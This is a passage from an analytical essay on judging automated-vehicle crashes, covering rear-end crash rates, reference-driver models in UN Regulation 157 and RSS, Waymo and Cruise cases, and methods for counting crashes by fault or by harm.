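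Li and colleagues classified 322 crashes of vehicles driving autonomously in California between 2018 and January 2024. The most common type, with 105 crashes, was a rear-end collision in which the vehicle in front had stopped. In another 35 rear-end collisions, the vehicle in front was slowing down. The researchers suspect that cautious or abrupt stops surprise human drivers, but they did not test this. The counts alone cannot confirm it, since drivers also rear-end stopped cars that humans are driving.

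### How often other drivers hit automated vehicles

Researchers need to know how often other drivers hit real fleets per mile to tell whether those fleets resemble Koopman's robotaxi. In *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, Goodall (2021) found that other vehicles hit automated test vehicles in California from behind 17.2 times per million miles from 2014 to early 2020. The rate for human drivers was 3.6 in a large study that recorded everyday driving. Both figures include bumps too slight to report to the police.

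Some of the difference came from where the vehicles drove. Waymo, which drove mostly in suburban Mountain View, had a rate of 10.4, not significantly higher than the human rate of 7.6 in business and industrial areas. Cruise, which tested in the centre of San Francisco, had a rate of 43.6, but Goodall had no good human rate for streets that busy.

Goodall also separated moving vehicles from stopped ones. In business areas, other drivers hit moving human-driven cars almost as often as moving automated ones. But they hit stopped automated vehicles 8.9 times per million miles and stopped human-driven cars 1.8 times. Goodall concluded that if the automated vehicles' behaviour contributed, the problem was more likely to be when and where they stopped than how sharply they slowed down.

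This separation is imperfect. In the worked example, the robotaxi that brakes at 8 m/s² has been stationary for about 0.4 seconds when the other car hits it, so the crash would count as one with a stopped vehicle, even though abrupt braking caused it. If the car behind had been only 8 metres away, it would have hit the robotaxi before the robotaxi stopped.

More recent figures for Waymo are better. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same urban areas, excluding motorways. It counted only crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police.

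| Rear-end crashes between two vehicles, per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Ran into the vehicle in front | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Another vehicle ran into it from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 |

Other drivers hit Waymos from behind an estimated 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars. The estimate is based on only 13 crashes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often. This is too uncertain to prove that Waymos are hit less often, but it makes a doubled rate like the one Koopman imagined very unlikely for Waymo in those years. Other companies do not publish enough mileage data for the same test.

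The figures also show why being hit from behind is so common in lists of Waymo crashes. In Teoh and colleagues' data, the Waymo was the vehicle in front in 13 of 15 rear-end collisions (87%), even though other drivers hit it no more often than usual. The share is high because Waymos so rarely run into anyone. It is therefore not evidence of strange braking, though a low rate of being struck doesn't rule that out either, since a car that usually stops smoothly could still cause a few crashes by stopping for no reason.

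### What Jang's ratio can and cannot detect

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares automated-vehicle crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of crashes reported to the police. It covers every operator of automated vehicles that files reports with NHTSA, including companies that do not publish their mileage. The rear-end comparison uses only crashes in which somebody had at least a suspected minor injury, an airbag went off, or a vehicle needed a tow.

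The method, called quasi-induced exposure, uses the vehicles that get hit as a substitute for mileage. In a rear-end collision, one vehicle strikes and the other is struck. If the struck vehicles simply happened to be in the way, a type of vehicle that does more driving will be struck more often. Dividing the number of times it strikes others by the number of times others strike it then gives a measure of how prone it is to run into people:

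$$R = \frac{\text{crashes in which the vehicle strikes another}}{\text{crashes in which another strikes the vehicle}}.$$

For human drivers as a whole, the ratio is 1, because every such collision has one driver in each role. For driverless vehicles, Jang found a ratio of 0.121, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.23. They struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck.

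Jang tried several definitions of a serious crash, partly because operators often tow their vehicles after minor damage. The ratio stayed between 0.077 and 0.150. Excluding the operator that dominates the data gave a ratio of 0.143, but so few crashes remained that the interval ran from 0 to 0.45. Teoh and colleagues' counts for Waymo, 2 and 13, give a similar ratio of 0.15, though the two studies draw on many of the same reports.

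The ratio is good evidence that these vehicles seldom run into the car in front. It is much weaker evidence of their overall safety, because it improves whenever other drivers hit them more often. Two invented fleets that drive the same distance as a group of human drivers illustrate this.

| | Strikes others | Others strike it | All rear-end crashes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 10 | 10 | 20 | 1 |
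| Smooth fleet | 1 | 8 | 9 | 0.125 |
| Abrupt fleet | 5 | 40 | 45 | 0.125 |

Both fleets have almost exactly the ratio that Jang found, but one has fewer than half as many crashes as the human drivers and the other has more than twice as many. Koopman's robotaxi, which never hits anyone, would have a perfect ratio of 0.

Jang acknowledged this bias, giving abrupt braking as an example, and looked for signs of it by checking how often the automated vehicle was stationary at impact. In several types of crash other than rear-end crashes, automated vehicles were stationary far more often than human-driven ones in the same position. For example, when two vehicles travelling in the same direction scraped sides, the automated vehicle was stationary in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles. But in rear-end crashes, 52% of automated vehicles were stationary, compared with 65% of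 human-driven ones. Jang concluded that the data do not show the bias affecting rear-end crashes.

That finding is somewhat reassuring about vehicles stopping in odd places, which would raise the share that were stationary. It provides little evidence about abrupt braking, because a car that brakes too hard may be hit either before or after it stops. The mileage figures are a better check, since the abrupt fleet in the table would have been hit four times as often as human drivers, and Waymo's vehicles were not. To measure the effect directly, researchers would need to know how hard each vehicle braked, why, and how close the following driver was.

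Much of the evidence consists of crash descriptions that the operators wrote. Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to sort these descriptions by type of crash, instructing it to identify the striking vehicle only from how the vehicles touched and to ignore who was to blame. In 26 crashes, the form's separate record of where the vehicles touched showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other. The model identified the automated vehicle as the striking one in only seven of these. Relying on the model would have reduced the automated vehicles' share of the striking role from 10.7% to 4.1%.

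Jang's explanation is that the model's output shifted towards the operators' framing. The main ratio therefore uses the form's record of the contact. Operators fill that in too, but it leaves less room for interpretation. People can also be swayed by wording, and both Understanding AI's reviewers and Teoh and colleagues worked from the operators' descriptions.

Teoh and colleagues examined 53 rear-end crashes involving automated vehicles from several companies, some with a human supervisor on board. The automated vehicle struck another vehicle in only three, but the researchers judged it the likely or possible main contributor in seven. In at least four crashes, it may therefore have been the main contributor without hitting another vehicle, and a rule that always blames the driver behind would have excused it.

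## Would a careful driver have avoided it?

Police blamed the lorry driver in Las Vegas and the inattentive driver in Denver, but the automated vehicles might still have avoided those collisions by driving better. The main alternative to a fault-based test is to check this in a simulator. Engineers reconstruct the collision and replace the automated vehicle's driving with that of a reference driver, a model of a careful, competent human, while leaving everyone else's movements unchanged. If the reference driver avoids the collision, the automated vehicle should have avoided it too, whoever started it.

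The answer depends on how soon the reference driver recognizes danger, how long it then takes to react and how hard it brakes, so regulators have had to set a value for each.

### UN Regulation 157

In 2021 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway without supervision. A human must still be ready to take over on request. The regulation originally applied at speeds up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. Its central requirement is that the system must not cause any collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" (quoted in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024).

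In all of the regulation's tests, another driver creates the danger: a slower car cuts in, the car ahead swerves away and reveals an obstacle, or the car ahead brakes sharply. The tests are therefore stricter than a literal reading of "cause", which would excuse a system for collisions that other drivers cause.

For cut-ins the regulation has a formula, which Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022), in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, explain. The time to collision, $T$, is the gap divided by the closing speed, $v$. The system must avoid the collision if

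$$T > \frac{v}{2 \times 6} + 0.35,$$

with $T$ in seconds and $v$ in metres per second. The 0.35 seconds allow for perceiving the danger and building up the brakes. After that, braking at 6 m/s² uses up $v^2/12$ metres of the gap before the two speeds match, and the car would cover that distance in $v/12$ seconds at the original closing speed.

In the earlier motorway example, a car at 10 m/s swerved in front of an automated vehicle at 20 m/s. At that closing speed, the formula gives 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 m. The regulation would excuse the collision because the gap was 10 m, but not if the gap had been 12 m. The fifth RSS rule gives nearly the same threshold, since a vehicle with a half-second response time, braking at 8 m/s², can avoid the collision if the gap is at least 11.25 m.

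The regulation also describes two simulated drivers, as guidance on which collisions are preventable. One, from Japanese experts, represents a "competent and careful" human. Once another car strays more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to move to the brake. It then brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away, and needs another 0.6 seconds to reach full braking of about 7.6 m/s².

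The Japanese model and the formula nearly agree, as Mattas and colleagues also found in their simulations. With the same closing speed of 10 m/s, the Japanese model needs a gap of about 20 m when the other car starts to stray, while the formula needs 11.8 m. The Japanese model would be much more lenient to the automated vehicle if both gaps were measured at the same moment, but the formula's gap is measured later, when the other car's wheel is 0.3 m over the lane marking. If a car 1.8 m wide drifts across a 3.5 m lane at 1 m/s, it takes about 0.8 seconds to get from the first point to the second, and the gap shrinks by 8 m in that time, to about 12 m.

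### The fuzzy model

The driver in both of those tests reacts only once there is an emergency. Mattas and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found recordings of drivers on German motorways who saw a cut-in coming and eased off a few seconds before the other car reached the lane marking. They designed the Fuzzy Safety Model to reproduce this behaviour, and it became the regulation's other simulated driver.

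"Fuzzy" refers to a kind of logic in which a statement can be partly true. RSS treats a gap as either safe or dangerous. The fuzzy model gives it a degree of danger between 0 and 1 and brakes in proportion. When one car follows another at the same speed or more slowly, braking starts at a gap of $g_{\text{start}}$ and reaches a comfortable maximum at $g_{\text{full}}$:

$$g_{\text{start}} = v_r\tau + \frac{v_r^2}{2b_{\text{comf}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f} + 4, \qquad g_{\text{full}} = v_r\tau + \frac{v_r^2}{2b_{\text{hard}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f} + 2.$$

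As in the RSS formula, $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The regulation sets the reaction time $\tau$ at 0.75 seconds, comfortable braking $b_{\text{comf}}$ at 4 m/s², hard braking $b_{\text{hard}}$ at 6 m/s², and the front car's braking $b_f$ at 7 m/s². The added metres are safety margins.

When two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, braking starts at a gap of 40.4 m, which happens to be the RSS safe distance in the running example. Below that gap, the two models behave very differently.

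| Gap between the cars | Fuzzy model brakes at | RSS requires braking of |
|---|---|---|
| 42 m | 0 | 0 |
| 35 m | 1.2 m/s² | At least 4 m/s² |
| 28 m | 2.7 m/s² | At least 4 m/s² |
| 21 m | 4 m/s² | At least 4 m/s² |

If the rear car is closing in and a collision is imminent, the model switches to a second measure of danger and brakes harder, at up to 6 m/s². For cut-ins, the model first uses the other car's sideways speed to predict whether the two paths will meet, so it can start braking while the other car is still in its own lane.

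### RSS as a reference driver

Researchers can simulate a driver who follows RSS and see which collisions that driver avoids, although RSS was not designed to represent a human. Mattas and colleagues did this with a version of RSS in which the driver brakes for a vehicle cutting in if both the lengthwise and sideways gaps remain unsafe. This braking goes beyond the ordinary proper response to a cut-in and is closer to what the fifth rule requires when braking can still prevent the collision.

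They compared all four reference drivers on drone recordings of German motorways. They picked the 99 most severe cut-ins from the recordings. None of these ended in a crash, so a good reference driver should avoid a crash in all 99. They also tested for needless braking, using 243,897 pairs of cars that travelled in adjacent lanes without changing lanes.

| Reference driver | Severe cut-ins it failed to survive, out of 99 | Pairs in which it braked needlessly |
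|---|---|---|
| Regulation's formula | 14 | 0 |
| Japanese model | 9 | 3 |
| RSS | 0 | 786 |
| Fuzzy model | 0 | 15,782 |

In the cut-ins where the formula and the Japanese model failed to avoid a collision, the real drivers never braked harder than 3 m/s². They avoided a crash by reacting early rather than through skilled emergency braking. An automated vehicle that crashed in the same situations could pass a test based on either model, even though ordinary drivers had avoided a collision.

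The fuzzy model braked needlessly in about 6% of the pairs, twenty times as often as RSS, but usually gently. When RSS braked, it braked hard, which could surprise the driver behind. RSS also caused collisions in some simulated cut-ins where the other car was drifting across slowly and the automated vehicle was much faster. The automated vehicle would have been safely past before their paths crossed, but braking put it in the other car's way.

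This comparison has two weaknesses. Mattas and colleagues were judging their own model against its competitors. Also, all 99 drivers avoided a crash, so the cut-ins can show that a reference driver is too weak but not that it is superhuman. For example, a model that could stop instantly would also have scored 99 out of 99.

### Checks against near-crashes

Everyday motorway driving is a mild test of the regulation's two simulated drivers. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) examines 38 cut-ins in which a driver had to brake suddenly to avoid a crash. The recordings came from a US study that fitted cameras and radar to the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers. For each cut-in, the researchers replaced the driver's braking with a constant speed, then let one of the simulated drivers take over. With no braking at all,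 24 of the 38 cut-ins would have ended in a crash.

The Japanese model crashed in three of the 38 events. It responded in 34, and in 27 of those it braked later than the real driver had. The median delay was half a second. In all three crashes the other car had moved sideways quickly. A human reacts faster to a car that moves across quickly than to one that drifts, but the model's reaction time is the same for both because it uses only the car's position in its lane.

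The fuzzy model never crashed. It braked earlier than the real driver in 28 events, typically by 0.7 seconds, and in five events by more than two seconds. It once braked for a car that was still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the Japanese model seems "neither competent nor careful" and that the fuzzy model may be too careful.

The conclusion about the Japanese model is convincing, since a careful driver should not crash where 38 ordinary drivers did not. The conclusion about the fuzzy model is weaker because the drivers it outperformed had all let the situation become an emergency, and a more careful driver might well have braked sooner. The needless braking in the German recordings is better evidence that the model is oversensitive.

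If the reference driver reacts too late, crashes that people avoid count as unpreventable, and the automated vehicle is excused for them. If it reacts too early, the vehicle is blamed for crashes that no human could have avoided. Olleja and colleagues give the example of a car that sways slightly within its lane and then, a second or two later, darts across. A model that braked at the first, harmless movement would be well clear by the time of the second, but a careful human would have ignored the first and might have crashed.

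Crash rates also depend on how the simulation is set up. De Gelder and Op den Camp tested the same four reference drivers in thousands of variations on German motorway traffic, some with a gap of only 0.2 seconds to the car in front. The Japanese model crashed in 27% of the cases where the car in front braked, while RSS and the fuzzy model crashed in well under 1%. Yet in Mattas and colleagues' simulations of the same manoeuvre, the Japanese model had no crashes. There it followed two seconds behind and began to react as soon as the front car braked, whereas de Gelder and Op den Camp's version did not react until a collision was less than two seconds away.

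Testers also simplify real traffic into a few numbers, such as each car's starting speed. De Gelder and Op den Camp showed that this can change the test result. For instance, if the simulation treats a lane change as instantaneous, the reference driver has less time to react and ends up in danger that it would have avoided in the original traffic. They recommend that the regulation require developers to justify such simplifications.

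### 408 collisions, three references

*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, the May 2026 study that supplied the earlier definition of "preventable", shows how much the choice of reference driver matters. Its system, CARS, trains a simulated car to drive into conflict with an automated vehicle. CARS produced 408 collisions using recorded city traffic from Boston and Singapore. The researchers replayed each one with a reference driver controlling the automated vehicle's speed, and did the same for collisions from two other kinds of road.

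| Reference driver | City streets | Chinese motorways | German roundabout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy model | 88.7% avoidable | 76.4% | 57.5% |
| Japanese model | 79.7% avoidable | 63.8% | 52.0% |
| RSS | 97.1% avoidable | 80.9% | 70.7% |

On city streets, all three reference drivers avoided 73.8% of the collisions and none of them avoided 2.2%. For the remaining 24%, or about 98 collisions, the answer depends on which reference driver the assessor picks.

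The models differ over how early and how hard a driver should have braked, which is a judgement about how much care to expect rather than a question of physics. If even one reference driver avoids a collision, it was physically possible to prevent it by braking, so at least 97.8% of the 408 collisions were preventable in that sense.

Anyone who claims that a vehicle could have prevented a crash should therefore name the reference driver they used. Calling a collision preventable without qualification is reasonable when all three models agree, as they do for nearly three-quarters of the CARS collisions. For the rest, it is more honest to give a range than a single figure.

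The results also complicate the contrast between fault and preventability. RSS, the fault-based model, was the most demanding of the three because it brakes early and hard. Once a conflict between cars is under way, an RSS vehicle with the fifth rule may have to prevent more collisions than a "competent and careful" human would. RSS is lenient in what it allows before the danger begins and in its assumptions about hidden pedestrians. CARS cannot test this leniency, since all of its road users are vehicles.

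The percentages also don't measure how many real crashes are preventable. CARS is designed to produce avoidable collisions, and its attacking cars accelerate and brake quite gently. The same fuzzy model classified 7%, 21% and 45% of the collisions from three other generators as avoidable. The reference drivers can only brake, which probably explains the low figures for the roundabout, where conflicts often come from the side.

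CARS describes a collision as the automated vehicle's responsibility if the reference driver would have avoided it, even though the other car was trained to attack. This is almost the reverse of RSS's original promise. But *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* points out that RSS does not explicitly consider whether a driver's departure from the rules caused the collision. CARS tests this directly by replaying the crash with different driving.

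### Waymo and the attentive human

Waymo has applied a similar test to its own software. In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers around Chandler, Arizona, where the company ran its taxi service. They put the software in the place of each driver involved. In the initiator role, it replaced the driver who had done something unexpected, such as running a red light, and in the responder role, it replaced the road user who had to react.

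The software avoided every collision as the initiator and 82% as the responder. The initiator figure is perfect mostly because a car that stops at red lights does not cause red-light crashes. The responder figure is more informative, but it compares the software with drivers in fatal crashes, many of whom the police had recorded as impaired.

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a 2022 follow-up by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, set a higher standard by comparing the software with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. Waymo (2022) acknowledges that nobody drives like this all the time. The model's response depends on how the situation develops and when the other road user's behaviour becomes surprising, not on a fixed reaction time, so it avoids the main flaw that Olleja and colleagues found in the Japanese model.

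In 16 of the reconstructed crashes, the software in the responder role got into a conflict that called for emergency action.

| | Waymo's software | Attentive human model |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 | 10 |
| Collisions not prevented | 4 | 6 |
| Reduction in the risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

The injury figures are more informative than the collision counts. The software reduced the risk of serious injury to 7% of its original level, and the modelled attentive human reduced it to 16%. The human model still hit somebody in six cases, but it made five of those collisions less severe. Labelling the six simply "not preventable" would have hidden that improvement.

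These results are dated. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) republished the study in April through SAE, an engineering association, but with the same 16 conflicts and the same figures, so it contains no evidence about Waymo's current software. Sixteen conflicts is also a small number, and Waymo ran the simulations itself.

A more basic limit of the method is that the attentive human takes over at the speed and position that the software had chosen before the conflict. Scanlon and colleagues do this deliberately, to isolate emergency braking and steering from what they call conflict avoidance, which includes keeping a good distance and slowing down where the view is blocked. But if the software approached too fast, the human starts at that same excessive speed. Waymo's comparison for the Santa Monica collision had the same limit.

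The study also left out cases in which another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, on the grounds that the car in front can do little about them. The test therefore cannot show whether a vehicle stops where other drivers do not expect it to.

A fuller test would give the reference driver its own approach speed. The simulation would start well before the conflict, and the reference driver would pass the school, the parked cars or the stationary minibus as a careful person would. The Scottish trial judge reasoned this way when he worked out how the driver should have approached the bus. Software would need a specified careful speed for each setting, and none of the models in Regulation 157 includes one.

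### The Cruise collision

The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 is a hard case for all of these tests. The woman was crossing against the signal at night when a human driver in the next lane hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her.

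The first impact and the dragging should be judged separately. For the first impact, the answer depends largely on when the reference driver's reaction time starts. If it starts when the woman landed in front of the car, there was very little time, and a model with a human reaction time might well have hit her too. The other driver created that emergency, and a fault-based rule would readily excuse the Cruise car.

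But the danger was visible earlier, because a pedestrian was standing in front of a moving car one lane away. An alert driver might have slowed down even without knowing what would happen next. A driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² needs nearly 12 m to stop from 20 mph but less than 5 m from 10 mph. A collision at the lower speed would also have been much gentler.

None of the reference drivers above could test whether a careful driver would have slowed. The models in Regulation 157 respond to vehicles that enter their own lane or brake ahead of them, but don't account for a collision in the next lane that might spread into theirs. Waymo's attentive human would start at whatever speed the car had when the conflict began. An assessor who used any of them would probably find the first impact unpreventable, even if a careful driver would have slowed earlier.

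The dragging is much easier to judge. A person who had just hit a pedestrian and could not see where she had gone would stay stopped and look for her. Nobody else's mistake forced the car to move. It had time to wait, and waiting would only have blocked a lane.

The standard tests would not detect the dragging, because they record only whether a collision happens. RSS has a similar gap, since its rules govern how a vehicle behaves before a collision. A vehicle could pass every cut-in test in Regulation 157 and still drag a person trapped underneath it. The comparison with a careful driver is still the right one, but it has to continue after the first contact.

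### The same standard in law

Koopman and Widen's proposal covers more of the Cruise case. They would hold an automated vehicle to the standard of care that negligence law applies to people, and hold the manufacturer responsible if a human who drove as the software did would have been negligent. A court could therefore consider the approach, the emergency and the aftermath separately, and would not have to excuse the dragging just because another driver caused the first impact.

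Their test assesses how the vehicle drove, whereas a simulation assesses whether a reference driver would have avoided the crash. The results can differ in either direction. A vehicle may drive with reasonable care and still have a crash that the fuzzy model would have avoided by braking two seconds before any human would. Another may pass a queue of schoolchildren much too fast and then have a crash that no reference driver could have prevented from that speed. Only the second vehicle was negligent, but if the simulation gives the reference driver the same approach speed as the vehicle, only the first vehicle would fail the comparison.

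A negligence test gives engineers no number to design to, and a court usually applies it only after somebody has been hurt. Regulation 157 lets a developer find out whether a vehicle passes before it goes on sale. The two tests can work together, with the simulated driver used for screening and the court free to decide that passing was not enough.

British law uses similar words to the UN regulation. In Britain, it is an offence, called careless driving, to drive below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles that aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". In June 2025 the government said it planned to implement the Act in the second half of 2027.

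The Act's standard is stricter than average driving, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. But a "level of safety" could describe a whole fleet or a single decision. A fleet might match careful drivers overall and still have some crashes that any careful driver would have avoided. Koopman and Widen's test would count each of those crashes against the manufacturer, however good the fleet's record.

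The UN is extending the same standard beyond motorway lane-keeping. According to *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving*, a UN working party adopted a draft global regulation on automated driving on 23 January 2026, and the World Forum was due to vote on it later that year. The draft requires a system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver and to be free from unreasonable risk. It also requires vehicles to record what they sensed and planned, and operators to report serious incidents. Those records would make it much easier to replay a real crash with a different driver.

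### A machine that could do better

A machine can meet a human benchmark without using its advantages over human drivers. With a closing speed of 10 m/s, the Japanese model needs about 20 m to avoid a car that starts to stray. A vehicle that began its response at the same moment, reacted in 0.35 seconds and braked at 6 m/s² would need only about 12 m. If the gap was 15 m, the vehicle could have avoided the collision but the human model could not, so a test based on that model would classify the collision as unpreventable. In Waymo's simulations, the software prevented at least two collisions that the simulated attentive human did not.

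This objection applies less to the formula in Regulation 157, which uses a machine's reaction time of 0.35 seconds. It applies even less to the fifth RSS rule, which requires a vehicle to use the braking it actually has. Another option is to compare the vehicle with a safe machine. *CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) trains simulated vehicles this way, holding each one responsible for the risk it adds beyond that of a safe reference policy, which need not imitate a person.

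But if regulators kept raising the standard to match the best software on the market, a system much safer than any human could fail. It makes more sense to treat the careful human driver as a minimum and to expect a manufacturer to explain any crash that its own vehicle had the sensors and brakes to prevent.

A harder objection to answer is that nobody can compute what is reasonable. Mattas and colleagues concede that a perfect deterministic model of a careful driver cannot exist, because people drive differently in different conditions. Recordings show how drivers behave, but not which of them were careful enough. Someone has to choose the reaction time, the distance a car may wander in its lane and the speed for passing a school, just as someone has to choose the braking limits in RSS.

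If a regulator sets the wrong reaction time, researchers can show the error by comparing the model with recordings of real drivers, as Olleja and colleagues did. It is harder to show that RSS is wrong to assume that a hidden child will not run out. RSS presents this assumption as what a driver is entitled to expect, so a crash in which a child does run out does not disprove it.

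## Counting crashes by fault or by harm

Replaying a collision with a reference driver requires a detailed reconstruction, so most people judge automated vehicles by a cruder measure, the number of crashes a fleet has per million miles. That number depends on which crashes are counted. According to Koopman, some supporters of robotaxis, and of Waymo in particular, want to count only crashes that were the vehicle's fault. People discussing safety in public often claim "no fatal crashes" when the accurate claim would be "no at-fault fatal crashes."

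### The case for leaving out blameless crashes

A company that runs driverless cars cannot control how the people behind them drive. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) counted 186 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in roughly the first nine months of 2026, and the Waymo was stopped in 82 of them. If a fleet moved to a city with worse drivers, its crash rate would rise even if its own driving stayed the same.

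Counting only at-fault crashes can also make a software defect easier to spot. Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes they studied, Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was the main contributor in five and possibly in another five. If a bad update doubled those ten crashes over the same mileage, the total would rise from 64 to 74. A regulator could easily attribute that rise to chance, since a count of that size typically varies by about eight either way. A rise from 10 to 20 would be much harder to attribute to chance.

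Robotaxis record far more about a crash than a human witness could report, which should make fault easier to establish. Insurers already decide fault every day to determine who pays.

### What liability claims measure

When a driver injures someone or damages their car, that person can make a third-party liability claim against the driver's insurance. The number of these claims per mile is a rough measure of how often a driver is at fault.

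Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues used insurance claims in a 2024 study by Waymo and Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, covering 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall. Compared with people driving new cars with modern driver-assistance systems, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The second comparison is fairer because many of the cars people drive are old and lack automatic braking.

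Liability claims can include scrapes that nobody reports to the police. But if another driver runs into a Waymo, the claim normally goes to that driver's insurer and does not count against Waymo, even if the Waymo's passenger is badly hurt. A count of claims also leaves out injured people who never file one, and it counts a bruise the same as a death.

Leaving out crashes that other drivers caused can hide large differences in total crashes. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes and are at fault in 50 of them. Over the same distance, a fleet with 92% fewer at-fault crashes would have four. If other drivers hit the fleet as often as they hit anyone else, it would have 54 crashes in total, 46% fewer than the human drivers. If they hit it twice as often, it would have 104, slightly more than the human drivers, even though its liability claims would be the same.

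### Koopman's objections

In *The AV Blame Game* (2022), Koopman argues that a vehicle that crashes twice as often as human drivers is twice as dangerous, even if it is never at fault. If a safety score leaves out crashes where the vehicle was not at fault, a company can't improve its score by preventing them. Similarly, slowing down for a careless pedestrian does not improve a plan's score if the vehicle's planner counts only at-fault crashes.

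Koopman also objects to companies judging themselves. They write their own crash reports and often keep the evidence private. In one case, two robotaxis hit the same towed vehicle, one after the other, and the company said the tow truck had positioned it "improperly". A recall later fixed the fault in the robotaxis. The wording of such reports can also sway outsiders. Jang found this effect in a language model that had been told to ignore blame.

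Courts are more independent, but they can take years, and meanwhile a company can describe itself as blameless. Many cases settle without any admission, so a company can "literally buy their way out of admitting fault". A pedestrian with moderate injuries may have no insurer to argue the case and a claim too small to attract a lawyer. A count based on legal outcomes could therefore miss some crashes in which robotaxis hurt people outside the vehicle.

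Blame is also often shared. Koopman describes a real crash in which a robotaxi turned left across the path of a speeding oncoming car, which hit its side, injuring one person in each vehicle. The company reported that the other driver was "at most fault", so the crash did not count against the robotaxi. The left turn was still a mistake, and a passenger was hurt because of it. Koopman's *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* gives the example of a vehicle that is 49% responsible for a crash but is counted as having no responsibility if the company rounds the other driver's 51% up to 100%.

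An independent panel with access to the recordings could solve most of these problems and record a 49% share of the fault as 49%. But even a perfect panel would give a vehicle no credit for avoiding crashes that others would have caused.

### How to divide a death

Counting every crash creates a different problem. If seven vehicles collide, one person dies and each vehicle's record shows a death, one death has become seven. Koopman avoids this by dividing each death equally among the vehicles in the crash. A fleet's rate is then

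$$\text{deaths per mile} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \frac{k_i\,d_i}{n_i},$$

where $M$ is the fleet's total mileage. Crash $i$ killed $d_i$ people and involved $n_i$ vehicles, of which $k_i$ belonged to the fleet.

Koopman divides each death equally among the vehicles in the crash. When Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes, one involving three vehicles and the other seven, he assigned the company one third of a death and one seventh, or 0.47 in total. A third fatal crash followed in Dallas on 7 August 2026. According to police, cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, a man entered the road, an SUV hit him and he fell into the opposite lane, where a Waymo hit him. Waymo said that its car had detected him and slowed to about 5 mph, and that he struck its left rear. Because two vehicles were involved, Koopman's rule would assign Waymo half of this death.

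| Fatal collision | Vehicles | Waymo's share |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona: a motorcyclist hits a Waymo and is thrown into the road | 3 | 0.33 |
| San Francisco: a pile-up that includes an empty Waymo | 7 | 0.14 |
| Dallas: an SUV knocks a pedestrian towards a Waymo | 2 | 0.50 |
| **Total** | | **0.98** |

The Los Angeles Times reported that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of the three, so a count of at-fault deaths would be zero.

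Equal shares do not depend on what anyone did. Waymo gets half of the Dallas death even if its car had almost stopped, and would have got only a seventh of the San Francisco death even if its car had caused the whole pile-up. Koopman accepts that somebody will always be unhappy, but argues that only this method matches a fleet's total deaths divided by its total miles. That is slightly overstated, because any shares that add up to one would preserve the total, including a rule that assigns the whole death to whoever was at fault. The advantage of equal shares is that nobody has to decide who was at fault first, and a death still counts when no driver was to blame, such as when a bridge collapses.

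Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, which gives a rate of 0.36 deaths per 100 million miles. A reader of Koopman's essay put the US average at 1.26 and argued that even a perfect driver would have a rate of about 0.6, because other people cause roughly half of the deaths. Waymo's true rate is probably a little lower than 0.36, since its mileage total excludes Dallas and all driving after June. But the US average includes rural roads and motorways, and one more fatal collision between two vehicles would raise Waymo's total by half.

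Koopman was less favourable, and considered Waymo's earlier score of 0.47 roughly comparable with a human figure of 0.63. But 0.63 is the probability that human drivers would have at least one fatal crash in 100 million miles if they average one over that distance. Waymo's score should be compared with the average itself, which is 1. The score was less than half of that, although two crashes are too few to prove much.

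Waymo prefers to count every crashed vehicle in full, for both human drivers and its own cars. It objects that dividing by the number of vehicles gives more weight to crashes with fewer vehicles. It also points out that federal crash reports give only the worst injury, not how many people were hurt, so nobody can use them to divide up injuries the same way.

Either method works if both sides of the comparison use it, but mixing them can mislead badly. At the US average, human drivers would have about 3.4 deaths in 271.3 million miles. The Waymo figure to compare with that is 0.98. Using its three fatal crashes instead might make its record look like an ordinary human one.

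### Waymo's record when every crash counts

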